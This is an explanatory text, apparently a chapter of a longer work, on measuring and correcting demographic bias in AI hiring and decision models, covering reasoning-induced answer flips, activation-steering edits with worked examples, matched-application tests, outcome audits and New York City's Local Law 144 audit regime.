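Reasoning also affects how biased a model's answers are. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) gave three open models records of people and asked them to predict high income, reoffending or a missed credit card payment. It paired each record with a copy that differed only in sex or race, and ran every pair with reasoning on and off. The table's figures cover all the pairs.

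| | Same answer with reasoning | Different answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer without reasoning | 37,208 | 3,508 |
| Different answers without reasoning | 620 | 68 |

Sex or race changed the answer in 688 pairs (1.7 percent) without reasoning and in 3,576 pairs (8.6 percent) with reasoning. Reasoning removed 620 differences but created more than five times as many new ones.

An auditor who compared only group averages would have missed this, because many of the flips cancelled out. Reasoning widened the gap between groups in four of the nine combinations of model and task, narrowed it in four and left it about the same in one. Flips in both directions could also mean that long reasoning magnifies any small change in wording, whether or not the change concerns a protected group. Even so, a person whose prediction changes with their sex has a reasonable complaint, regardless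 of the average.

Pan and colleagues studied the reasoning without relying on what it mentions. They cut each chain of thought into ten equal parts, made the model answer after each one, and compared the probability of a "yes" for the two versions in each pair. Among the pairs where reasoning created a difference, the average gap in probability was 2.4 percentage points without reasoning and 83.5 points at the end of it. Often the model kept its first answer for one version and gradually moved away from it for the other. An auditor who can interrupt the model and read its probabilities can use this method to find where it starts to treat two applicants differently, even if no sentence there mentions sex.

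Other experiments have had mixed results on whether reasoning helps. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, five leading models gave more consistent moral judgements across versions of a case with different demographics when they reasoned first. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) tested five models on questions about gender stereotypes and found that asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some and hurt others. The tasks differ too much to support one general answer. An employer that will use a hiring model with reasoning switched on should test it that way.

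### Gaps that return in realistic settings

The test setting matters as much as the model's reasoning. Earlier researchers had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could nearly eliminate race and gender gaps in artificial tests. Karvonen and Marks replicated this result. They then kept the instructions against bias but made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

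The gaps came back, reaching 12 percentage points in interview rates. The gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no for jobs at Meta. These gaps disappeared when the models gave brief reasoning first, but returned when the researchers also asked for only the top candidates. In that last test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude Sonnet 4, which rejected nearly everyone.

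Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The résumés in each pair were otherwise identical, so the gap is a bias in the sense of an unjustified difference. Karvonen and Marks suspected that remarks about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted those remarks.

A company could therefore test a model with a short, generic prompt, find no gap, and then unknowingly introduce one by adding its own job information. Even these tests were simpler than real hiring, since they typically lacked detailed job descriptions.

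### Moving applicants to a midpoint

Rewriting the instructions for every setting is impractical, so Karvonen and Marks tried changing the model's activations instead. They looked for a direction in the space of possible activations that separates two groups. In the earlier example of a network with two units, a long career gap corresponded to the activations (1, 0), so "career gap" was a direction in that space. Sex and race can also correspond to directions.

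To find the direction for sex, they ran a model on short invented decisions about women and men and averaged its activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ for women and r₂ for men. They subtracted one from the other and divided each number in the result by σ, the usual variation of that activation, so that a few very large activations would not dominate:

d = (r₁ − r₂) / σ

Dividing d by its own length gives u, a direction of length 1. If v is the list of activations for a new applicant, the applicant's position along this direction is v·u, which means multiplying each number in v by the matching number in u and adding the results. The midpoint between the two groups is

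m = (r₁·u + r₂·u) / 2

When the model reads a real application, the edit moves its activations to that midpoint and leaves every direction at right angles to u alone:

v′ = v − (v·u − m)u

The researchers did this at every layer and for every word or piece of a word, using one direction for sex and another for race.

Suppose a network has only two activations, which vary equally, so dividing by σ doesn't change the direction. Women average (5, 6) and men average (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). Women's average position along u is 7.8 and men's is 2.8, so the midpoint is 5.3. A woman and a man with the same qualifications apply, and the network scores each by adding the two activations.

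| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Activations before the edit | (6, 4) | (3, 0) |
| Position along u | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Score before the edit | 10 | 3 |
| Activations after the edit | (5.1, 2.8) | (5.1, 2.8) |
| Score after the edit | 7.9 | 7.9 |

The woman moves back by 1.5 along u and the man moves forward by 3.5, so they end at the same point and get the same score.

In the four open models that Karvonen and Marks edited, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every realistic setting, and usually below 1 point. The edit worked on real résumés with different prompts, which is encouraging because they had found the directions using invented cases.

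The edit also worked on résumés without names. The researchers added membership of a college's alumni network, either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and editing the race direction greatly reduced the gap. A college might also signal prestige or location, but the researchers had found the direction without using colleges, so the gap probably arose because the models were inferring race, which neither the résumé nor the chain of thought would have shown.

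### What the edit costs

The edit can also remove useful information that overlaps with the direction. In the two-activation network, suppose another year of experience raises the first activation by 1, which adds 1 to the score before the edit. This increase has a component of 0.6 along u. The edit removes that component and leaves (0.64, −0.48), which adds only 0.16 to the score, so it equalizes the sexes but also removes most of the effect of experience.

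A real model has thousands of activations, so one direction usually overlaps much less with any given qualification. Some overlap is still likely, because models spread each concept over many units. Karvonen and Marks measured the damage with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and also recorded the share of candidates each model accepted in the realistic tests.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
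|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Three of the models lost little general ability, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points and began accepting many more candidates. The researchers attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, which is hard to believe for Gemma-3 12B. If two groups of equal size differ by 12 points, moving both to a rate somewhere in between changes the overall rate by at most 6 points. Gemma-3 12B's overall rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit probably changed how the model judged candidates in general. In the simple tests, where there was little bias to correct, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

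Moving the position along u to the midpoint damages the model less than setting it to zero. Setting it to zero would move both applicants in the example to (1.92, −1.44), far from anything typical of either group. In early trials, this left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) presents an adjustable way to trade accuracy for a smaller effect of a sensitive trait. The method shifts activations away from the direction associated with the trait, at a strength the user sets, and a strength of zero leaves the model unchanged. The user measures accuracy and the trait's remaining effect at several strengths, then picks one. These measurements show how much accuracy is lost at each strength, but someone still has to decide how much to give up.

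### Where editing works less well

Editing has had mixed results elsewhere. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had already tried it on two small models that decided university admissions and job applications. Instructions were unreliable too. One measure of Gemma 2B's racial bias in hiring more than doubled when the model was told not to discriminate, and it rejected everybody when told that demographic traits must not influence the decision.

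They searched for a group of 500 directions in Gemma's activations that together captured race, then replaced each applicant's values along them with the average for all races. This reduced the bias by 37 to 57 percent. But changing the format of the prompt could make the edit fail, which suggests that the model represented race differently in different prompts. Karvonen and Marks chose their test partly because of this problem, and their edit worked much better on new prompts. Their models were larger and their method was different, so either could explain the improvement.

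Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied film recommendations using matched conversations in which a user either did or did not drop hints about their race, gender or age, such as mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration. For each pair, they measured how much the hints changed the model's activations and its recommendations. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, and larger changes in activations tended to accompany larger changes in recommendations. The highest correlation in any test was 0.87. Hints that the user was White hardly changed the recommendations, and the correlation was weak.

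Activations can show which conversations a hint about a user's demographics has affected, which the text alone might not. In three small models, removing the direction in the activations that corresponds to a hint worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping. But when a user gave hints about two traits, Yan and colleagues could not always remove the effect of one without disturbing the other. Their success depended on the model and the trait.

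Racial bias has sometimes been harder to remove than gender bias. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) switched off the internal features linking demographic groups to professions. The best result for gender cut the bias by 17.3 percent but raised a separate bias about education by 2.6 percent. For race, every version made the bias worse and reduced accuracy. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) compressed the gender direction in models that recommend products or media, and confirmed that the internal difference had shrunk. It concluded that this direction was not the only cause of the differences in recommendations. An auditor therefore has to measure the decisions again after an edit, because a successful change inside the model does not guarantee fairer results.

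### Equal decisions with race still in the activations

A model's decisions can also look fair while its activations still distinguish between groups. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. The model approved 27.27 percent of applicants with White names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, 12 favoring the applicant with the White name and 10 favoring the one with the Black name (McNemar statistic of about 0.05).

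Yet the average difference between the activations for Black and White names grew through nearly all of the model's 48 layers before shrinking in the last. The researchers tested whether this difference could affect decisions by multiplying it and adding it back to the activations. When they added it at 40 times its natural size in some of the middle layers, almost all of 32 approvals for applicants with White names became denials. Shifting the activations for applicants with Black names in the White direction changed far fewer decisions. In another model, Qwen2.5 14B, the method was most effective on applicants with Black names.

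This shows that Gemma holds information about race that could affect its decisions if something amplified it. It does not show that Gemma discriminates, because at its natural strength the difference left the approval rates practically equal. But Tripathy and Buckmann could bring out large gaps by rewording the instructions or training the model slightly further. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, ordinary company information brought out gaps in models that had looked fair.

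A push of 40 times the natural size may also disrupt a model in ways that have little to do with race. The researchers checked for this by repeating the test with differences between sets of names from the same racial group, which flipped far fewer decisions. This only partly rules out the problem, because those differences were smaller and multiplying them by the same number gave a weaker push.

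Tripathy and Buckmann also looked for a representation of race without steering the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that tries to separate activations into individual concepts, to look for concepts that were more active for one group's names. None of the concepts they found was recognizably related to race. Information about race may be spread too widely, or the autoencoder may have been too small to isolate it. Karvonen and Marks explored whether concepts inside a model could predict how biased it would become in realistic settings. They saw a possible connection but had too few models to trust it, and they could not consistently predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

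Pearman and colleagues concluded that gender bias remains in a model's activations even when the model reasons step by step. Their evidence is that a second model could predict from the activations whether the answer would be stereotyped. But a model computes its answer from its activations, so they should predict the answer whether or not bias caused it. To establish a cause, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change.

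### Who can use these methods

An auditor has to name an attribute before looking for its direction. One who did not suspect that writing style affected loan decisions would never gather formal and informal examples to compare. Arcuschin and colleagues' search could suggest attributes to test, since it needs only permission to submit applications and read the answers. Karvonen and Marks made edits for only two contrasts, Black versus White and male versus female, so their results do not show whether the method would work for age, disability or other groups.

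Editing also requires access to the activations, which customers of closed models do not have, and at least one closed model released in 2026 still has a measurable bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota et al., 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, among others, gave higher scores to Japanese résumés with women's names. Across the five models tested, an instruction to ignore gender made no meaningful difference. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the effect, but as the college experiment showed, other details can still reveal a person's group.

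Some newer models show less bias in simple tests. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found no significant gap by race or gender for GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, though GLM-5.1 favoured Black candidates by 1.6 percentage points. They switched off GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning and used short prompts that asked for a one-word answer, so their results cannot show whether company details would bring a gap back, or whether the reasoning would mention it. Karvonen and Marks, Yan and colleagues, and Tripathy and Buckmann all edited the activations of models released in 2025 or earlier, so it is uncertain how well this editing works on the newest models.

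An owner who can edit a model still has to decide what a fair result would be. In the two-activation example, the edit could have moved everyone to the women's average position instead of the midpoint, and both applicants would have scored 11.4. At the men's average, both would have scored 4.4. All three edits treat the two applicants equally, but if the pass mark is 10, both get an interview when the edit uses the women's average and neither does under the other two.

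Removing the direction for sex also does not remove every disadvantage that falls mostly on one sex. If the delivery company used a language model to choose dispatchers, the edit could give a man and a woman with the same two-year career gap the same score. But the women in its applicant pool had longer gaps on average than the men, so if the model penalized career gaps, it would still select women at a lower rate.

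## Testing for bias without opening the system

Outcome tests do not require looking inside a model, so some researchers think opacity matters less than it seems, as long as outsiders can submit test cases or examine the results. On this view, an auditor of the dispatcher tool should ask for the applications and decisions but does not need to inspect the model.

### Questioning software and questioning a recruiter

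Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove than it is when people make the decisions. A recruiter accused of passing over women may lie, or may honestly not know, because people often choose automatically and construct their reasons afterwards. An investigator also cannot make the recruiter forget an application and read it again under a man's name.

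Kleinberg and colleagues accept that algorithms are opaque. They argue that nobody can determine what an algorithm will do by reading its code, so an investigator has to run it. That claim describes a large neural network well but is too strong for a formula with three weights. An investigator can run an algorithm as often as necessary and can also examine how its builders made it.

The "screener" is a program that scores applicants, and the "trainer" is the program that produced the screener from past data. An investigator can ask whether the screener would have scored a woman higher without her career gap, and whether the trainer would have produced a different screener if the company had set it to predict something else. The answers help the investigator attribute a difference in selection rates to particular choices.

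Suppose an investigator obtains the delivery company's records and reruns the process on the same 350 applicants, selecting 90 each time. The figures after the first row are invented.

| Version of the tool | Men selected | Women selected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 of 150 (20%) | 10 points |
| Trained to predict supervisors' ratings instead of the old recruiters' choices | 54 (27%) | 36 (24%) | 3 points |
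| The same, without distance from the depot | 52 (26%) | 38 (25.3%) | 0.7 points |

Seven of the ten points come from the decision to imitate the old recruiters, and about two more come from using distance. The rest reflects other differences between the applicants, such as experience. The split can depend on the order in which the investigator makes the changes, and a court would still have to decide whether the company had a good reason to consider distance. Even so, no one could separate the causes of a recruiter's judgement in this way.

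Such testing depends on records, so Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to store every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and make it available for experiments. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect, so their argument is mostly about what good rules would make possible.

Good rules could not supply the missing records. Supervisors rated only the people the old recruiters hired, so the retrained tool in the table would learn nothing about the women those recruiters turned away. People also still make decisions around the software. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) found that staff at Barcelona's public employment agency choose the search terms and draw up the shortlists without recording their reasons. The company that makes the search software has not disclosed its matching rules, even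 to the agency. An investigator could not rerun the staff's choices or the search.

### Whether machines face a stricter standard

It may be unfair to demand that software be transparent if human reasoning is just as hidden. John Zerilli and colleagues raised this objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They worried that regulators were setting an unrealistically high standard for automated decisions because they overestimated how transparent people are. We ask judges for their reasons, not for a description of what their neurons did, and Zerilli and colleagues argue that an algorithm's decisions should need only the same kind of justification.

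This is a good argument against demanding a complete account of a network's calculations, which would not help a rejected applicant anyway, but a weaker one against demanding records and tests. One biased recruiter affects one employer's applicants, while pymetrics, the vendor that screens people with games, served 156 employers. Software is also easy to rerun, and it is reasonable to require evidence that a system can provide even if a person could not. Kleinberg and colleagues effectively accept such a double standard, since they want detailed records from people who build algorithms.

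The comparison with people matters more when deciding whether to use an algorithm at all. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research on pre-trial release in New York, which found that ranking defendants by predicted risk could, in principle, reduce the number jailed by 42 percent with no increase in crime. Most of the benefit would go to Black and Hispanic people, who make up nine in ten of those in jail. A tool with a measurable bias might still be better than the judges or recruiters it would replace, but finding out requires testing both.

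### Sending matched applications

Long before employers used machine learning, economists tested recruiters for bias without seeing how they made decisions. In a correspondence test, researchers send employers invented applications that are alike except for one attribute, usually a name that suggests the applicant's race or sex, and compare how often each version gets a reply. Because the researchers assign the names at random, a difference beyond chance must come from how employers respond to the names.

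Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters reported one of the largest such tests in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). Bommasani and colleagues used this study's 83,000 applications to 108 companies for comparison. Having a distinctively Black name reduced an applicant's chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points. Men and women did about equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

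The size of the study matters because employers ignore most applications, whatever the name on them. If about a quarter get a reply and the replies are independent, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 41,500 is 0.3 percentage points. A gap of 2.1 points is seven times that, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the average company received only about 770 applications, for which the standard error is 3.1 points, so the gap at a single company would have to be about 6 points to reach the usual threshold for significance. After correcting for the number of companies tested, Kline and colleagues could identify 23 that discriminated against Black applicants.

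Tests of software can be much larger. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, told language models to act as hiring managers and gave them 120 real, anonymous résumés. They put 50 men's and women's names in turn on every résumé, then repeated the test with 25 gender-neutral names, each followed by "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them". For each version, they asked how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay. With four variants of the instructions, most of the models received about 180,000 queries each, more than twice the number of applications in the test of 108 companies.

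Across all the models, women were about 14 percent more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés, and their qualifications were generally rated higher. But most of the models, though not GPT-4 or Gemini, recommended lower pay for women. The largest gap was in consulting, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men, but with all industries combined the gap was under 3 cents. For most of the models, testers would have reached opposite conclusions about which sex was favoured depending on whether they asked only about hiring or only about pay.

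The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. Gerszberg and colleagues' bias score is also questionable. It is 1 minus a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The percentages are more informative because, with thousands of answers for each sex, even a trivial gap can have a p-value near zero and so a bias score near 1.

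Asking for reasons also changed the results, making the models 15 to 40 percent less likely to hire anyone, depending on the names and the other instructions. An auditor who adds such a request to make a model easier to inspect is therefore no longer testing the model as the employer uses it.

### Comparing real results

A correspondence test that changed only the applicant's name would find nothing wrong with the dispatcher tool. The tool uses neither name nor sex, so both versions of an application would get the same score. Its impact ratio would still be 0.67, because among real applicants, women have longer career gaps than men. To detect this with invented applications, a tester has to suspect career gaps and vary them. An outcome audit, which compares the results of real people, would reveal the difference without anyone having to guess its cause.

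Galdón-Clavell, who works at the auditing firm Eticas, audited the Barcelona agency in this way. The audit covered about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Overall, the results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable. Within mid-salary jobs, however, women were shortlisted at 0.786 times the rate of men, and for women aged 46 to 55 the ratio was 0.77. The ratio was 0.295 for people recorded as non-binary, but there were only 285 of them.

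Women and men in those jobs almost certainly had different rates. It is less certain which side of the conventional 0.8 threshold the true ratio is on, because the measured ratio of 0.786 is so close to it. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an auditor who looked at a single year could have reached a quite different verdict.

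Galdón-Clavell compared the records with official labour statistics and found that they included no candidates aged 55 or over, although people of that age made up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force. An impact ratio could not have revealed this absence, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate.

The audit could not establish why any of these differences arose. The records contained no information on candidates' skills or experience, so some differences might have been justified. The agency also kept no record of the people its searches left out, so it could not tell whether the software was less likely to show some groups to its staff.

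### What outside testers often lack

An outcome audit requires data on who belongs to which group, and 24 percent of the Barcelona records lacked the candidate's gender. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that such data can also be needed to correct a bias. If teachers write weaker recommendations for students of one race, only an algorithm that takes race into account can detect that those students later do better than their letters suggest.

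Testers also need access. Economists can apply for advertised jobs without asking the employer, but a tester could hardly test pymetrics' games this way, since no one can play a dozen games identically twice. Bommasani and colleagues had the company's results only because pymetrics chose to share them.

Even a tester with permission can miss bias. Karvonen and Marks found that racial gaps absent from tests with short prompts returned when they added ordinary details about a company. Pooling jobs can hide a difference that affects one of them, as Dunham (2026) warned employers in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. A company may also replace a model the day after submitting it for testing, unless it has committed itself to one version through the cryptographic method that Kroll and colleagues propose or some other method.

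### What more access adds

Some of these gaps disappear when an auditor has more access to the system. The table lists what an auditor of a hiring model could do with each kind of access.

| Access to | What the auditor can do | What may remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Compare the selection rates of groups | Differences that averaging conceals |
| The model's answers to queries | Submit matched applications and search for unexpected factors | How the model treats the people who really apply |
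| The weights | Run unlimited tests, examine activations, retrain or edit the model | Where the training data came from and how the employer uses the scores |
| Data, code and company documents | Check what the model had to predict, which alternatives the builders rejected and who changed the pass mark | Decisions that nobody recorded |

Galdón-Clavell reports that Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. They called for access to a model's internal workings and for "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how a company developed and deployed the model. The examples so far support outside-the-box access more strongly. Knowing that the hospital software predicted cost was enough to explain its racial bias, while tools that read activations had mixed results in finding planted behaviours.

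The best kind of access depends on whether the auditor wants to detect a difference, explain it or find out whether anyone intended it. The access in one row of the table does not always include the access in the row before. An auditor with only a spreadsheet of applicants and decisions could calculate the dispatcher network's impact ratio, but an auditor who had the network's weights and no records of real applicants could not.

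### A law that requires published audits

Under the New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021), an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked its outcomes for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that the tool will be used and which characteristics it will assess, and let them request an alternative. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, according to its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

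The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. A company that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe nearly $550,000. The fines are for failing to audit, publish or notify. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so the delivery company could publish its ratio of 0.67 and still comply.

Many employers can also decide that the law does not apply to them. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules limit this to cases where an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. The law does not cover an employer that gives the score and an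 interview equal weight, and outsiders can seldom check how much weight a recruiter gave to each.

Few employers published anything in the first months. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices from 13 (3.3 percent). The other 95 percent did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that posted nothing broke the law. A company that expects a bad result has a reason to read the law's definition narrowly, so the published ratios may be better than typical ones.

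### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. The city kept no public list, and some employers replaced old results with new ones at the same web address. The researchers found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits. All of these low ratios involved race, or race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' earlier finding that 96 percent of ratios were above 0.8, because their 13 distinct reports contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each, and a report could easily have one low ratio among many high ones.

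Missing data made the ratios hard to trust. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the calculation left those people out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has a applicants, of whom s were selected, and x other applicants are of unknown group, then the group's true selection rate lies between two extremes:

s/(a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x)

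Suppose 50 more people had applied to be dispatchers without giving their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate would be 30/200 (15 percent) if the tool rejected them all and 80/200 (40 percent) if it selected them all. With the men's rate held at 30 percent, the impact ratio would lie between 0.5 and 1.33.

Within these limits, 70 percent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to the same group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent. The missing data therefore make many results uncertain, but they do not show that the tools are biased.

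The law also allows auditors to combine data from several employers, and to use "test data" if there are too few real results. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington contained identical figures that seemed to come from the same analyses. In some audits based on test data, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores could not show how a tool treats people. Most audits did not identify the job concerned, and without version numbers it was hard to know whether a tool had changed from one year to the next.

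For tools that give scores, auditors must report the share of each group that scored above the median score of everyone assessed. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The official ratio between the two groups' rates is 1. If the company interviews the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. This criticism comes from within the industry, as Filippi and colleagues work at Holistic AI, which sells such audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

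### Enforcement up to late 2026

The city has relied mainly on complaints from the public. Complaints can work when a landlord illegally keeps a deposit, because the tenant knows what happened. But a job applicant may not know that software rejected her, especially if the employer broke the law by not sending her a notice. Researchers at Cornell, Data & Society and Consumer Reports also concluded that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

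In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department had received few complaints. Mayuga added that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this when the law passed.

In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. They did not need to open the tools, because the problems were in documents the companies had already published.

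The department agreed to ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations and to part of another. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found. Timko and Schmidt wrote this account, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits and may gain from stricter enforcement. They also report that the department had rarely taken enforcement action and had not checked whether the companies fixed the problems.

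A new commissioner, Samuel Levine, took over in early 2026 with more money and staff. In May, he listed the year's cases against delivery apps, restaurants, a used-car dealer and others, but none under Local Law 144 (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). That month, a council member introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office within the department, where people could complain about algorithms, according to Hoodline (2026). In the autumn, Levine set out a strategy that emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

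By November 2026, lawyers were advising companies to prepare. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making as one of the department's priorities and notes its new research and analytics division. It recommends that companies inventory their automated hiring tools. The department has also agreed to interview employers and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of their tools. Investigators could then submit their own applications instead of relying on the published ratios.

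## Whether bias that has been exposed gets corrected

Under New York's hiring law, the delivery company could publish its figure of 0.67 every year and leave the weight on career gaps unchanged. The last premise of the argument for transparency is that the people responsible will correct the bias it exposes. Correction requires someone to read the figure, object to it and have some power over the company.

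### Seeing a system and governing it

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2016) lists ten reasons why looking at a system may not give people insight into it, or why that insight may not let them govern it. People who call for transparency tend to assume that both steps work. Several of the ten reasons bear directly on bias.

Exposure often works through shame, which has little effect on an organization that can safely ignore it. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, which trade in personal information and have so far proved more powerful than the calls for them to be open. If a bad practice continues after everyone knows about it, the public may only become more cynical.

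Transparency also leaves a lot of work to individuals. To benefit from a company's audit, a woman considering a job as a dispatcher would have to find it, understand what a ratio of 0.67 means, and have somewhere better to apply. Companies can make this harder by disclosing too much. A firm required to hand over its records might print them on hundreds of reams of paper, and a hiring vendor could publish ratios for thousands of positions without pointing out the bad ones.

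People who can see all of a system may still not know what to fix. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers had full access to the system but could not say precisely where the fault lay. Disclosed code and training data also go out of date when the system changes.

Ananny and Crawford therefore recommend looking across a system as well as inside it. For the dispatcher tool, that would mean examining the recruiters whose decisions trained it, the manager who set the pass mark and whoever could order a change. Because they argue from history and theory, they cannot establish how often exposure fails. They offer the ten limits as a starting point for designing better forms of accountability, not as a defense of secrecy.

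### Who is paying attention

Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, meaning people informed enough to challenge it and willing to do so.

Their best example is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions. Its developers published it so that anyone could examine the details. Few people looked at the documentation, but the developers felt that people became less inclined to dispute the results once the model was open, apparently because openness made it more believable. This is the developers' impression of one model, but it resembles the experiment in which people who saw more charts agreed more often with a biased prediction about the bar exam.

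Experts can be too close to a model to be critical. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British pensions model, and was well qualified because it used the same type of model. Kemper and Kolkman think that, for the same reason, it was unlikely to question whether that type of model was a good idea.

They conclude that transparency without a critical audience risks being an empty gesture. It can still have some effect, because a company may behave better if it merely expects someone to look. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham made this argument in the 1790s, writing that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave".

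An audience can also form after the disclosure, since few people will learn to examine hiring models if none are available. One capable reader can be enough, because a journalist who finds a bias can explain it to everyone else. ProPublica published the Broward County records along with its article on COMPAS, and researchers were still using those records for new experiments in 2026. However, such an audience may have no power over the company, and a company that expects scrutiny can avoid the test instead of preventing the bias.

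### What happened after researchers named three companies

Facial analysis is one of the few areas in which researchers measured bias before and after exposing it. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. The researchers submitted photographs of members of parliament, as a paying customer could have done, and did not need to see inside the programs.

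They sent the results to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the maker of Face++, in December 2017, and the companies' names became public in February 2018. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is each program's highest group error rate minus its lowest, in percentage points.

| Program | Named in 2018 | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
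|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

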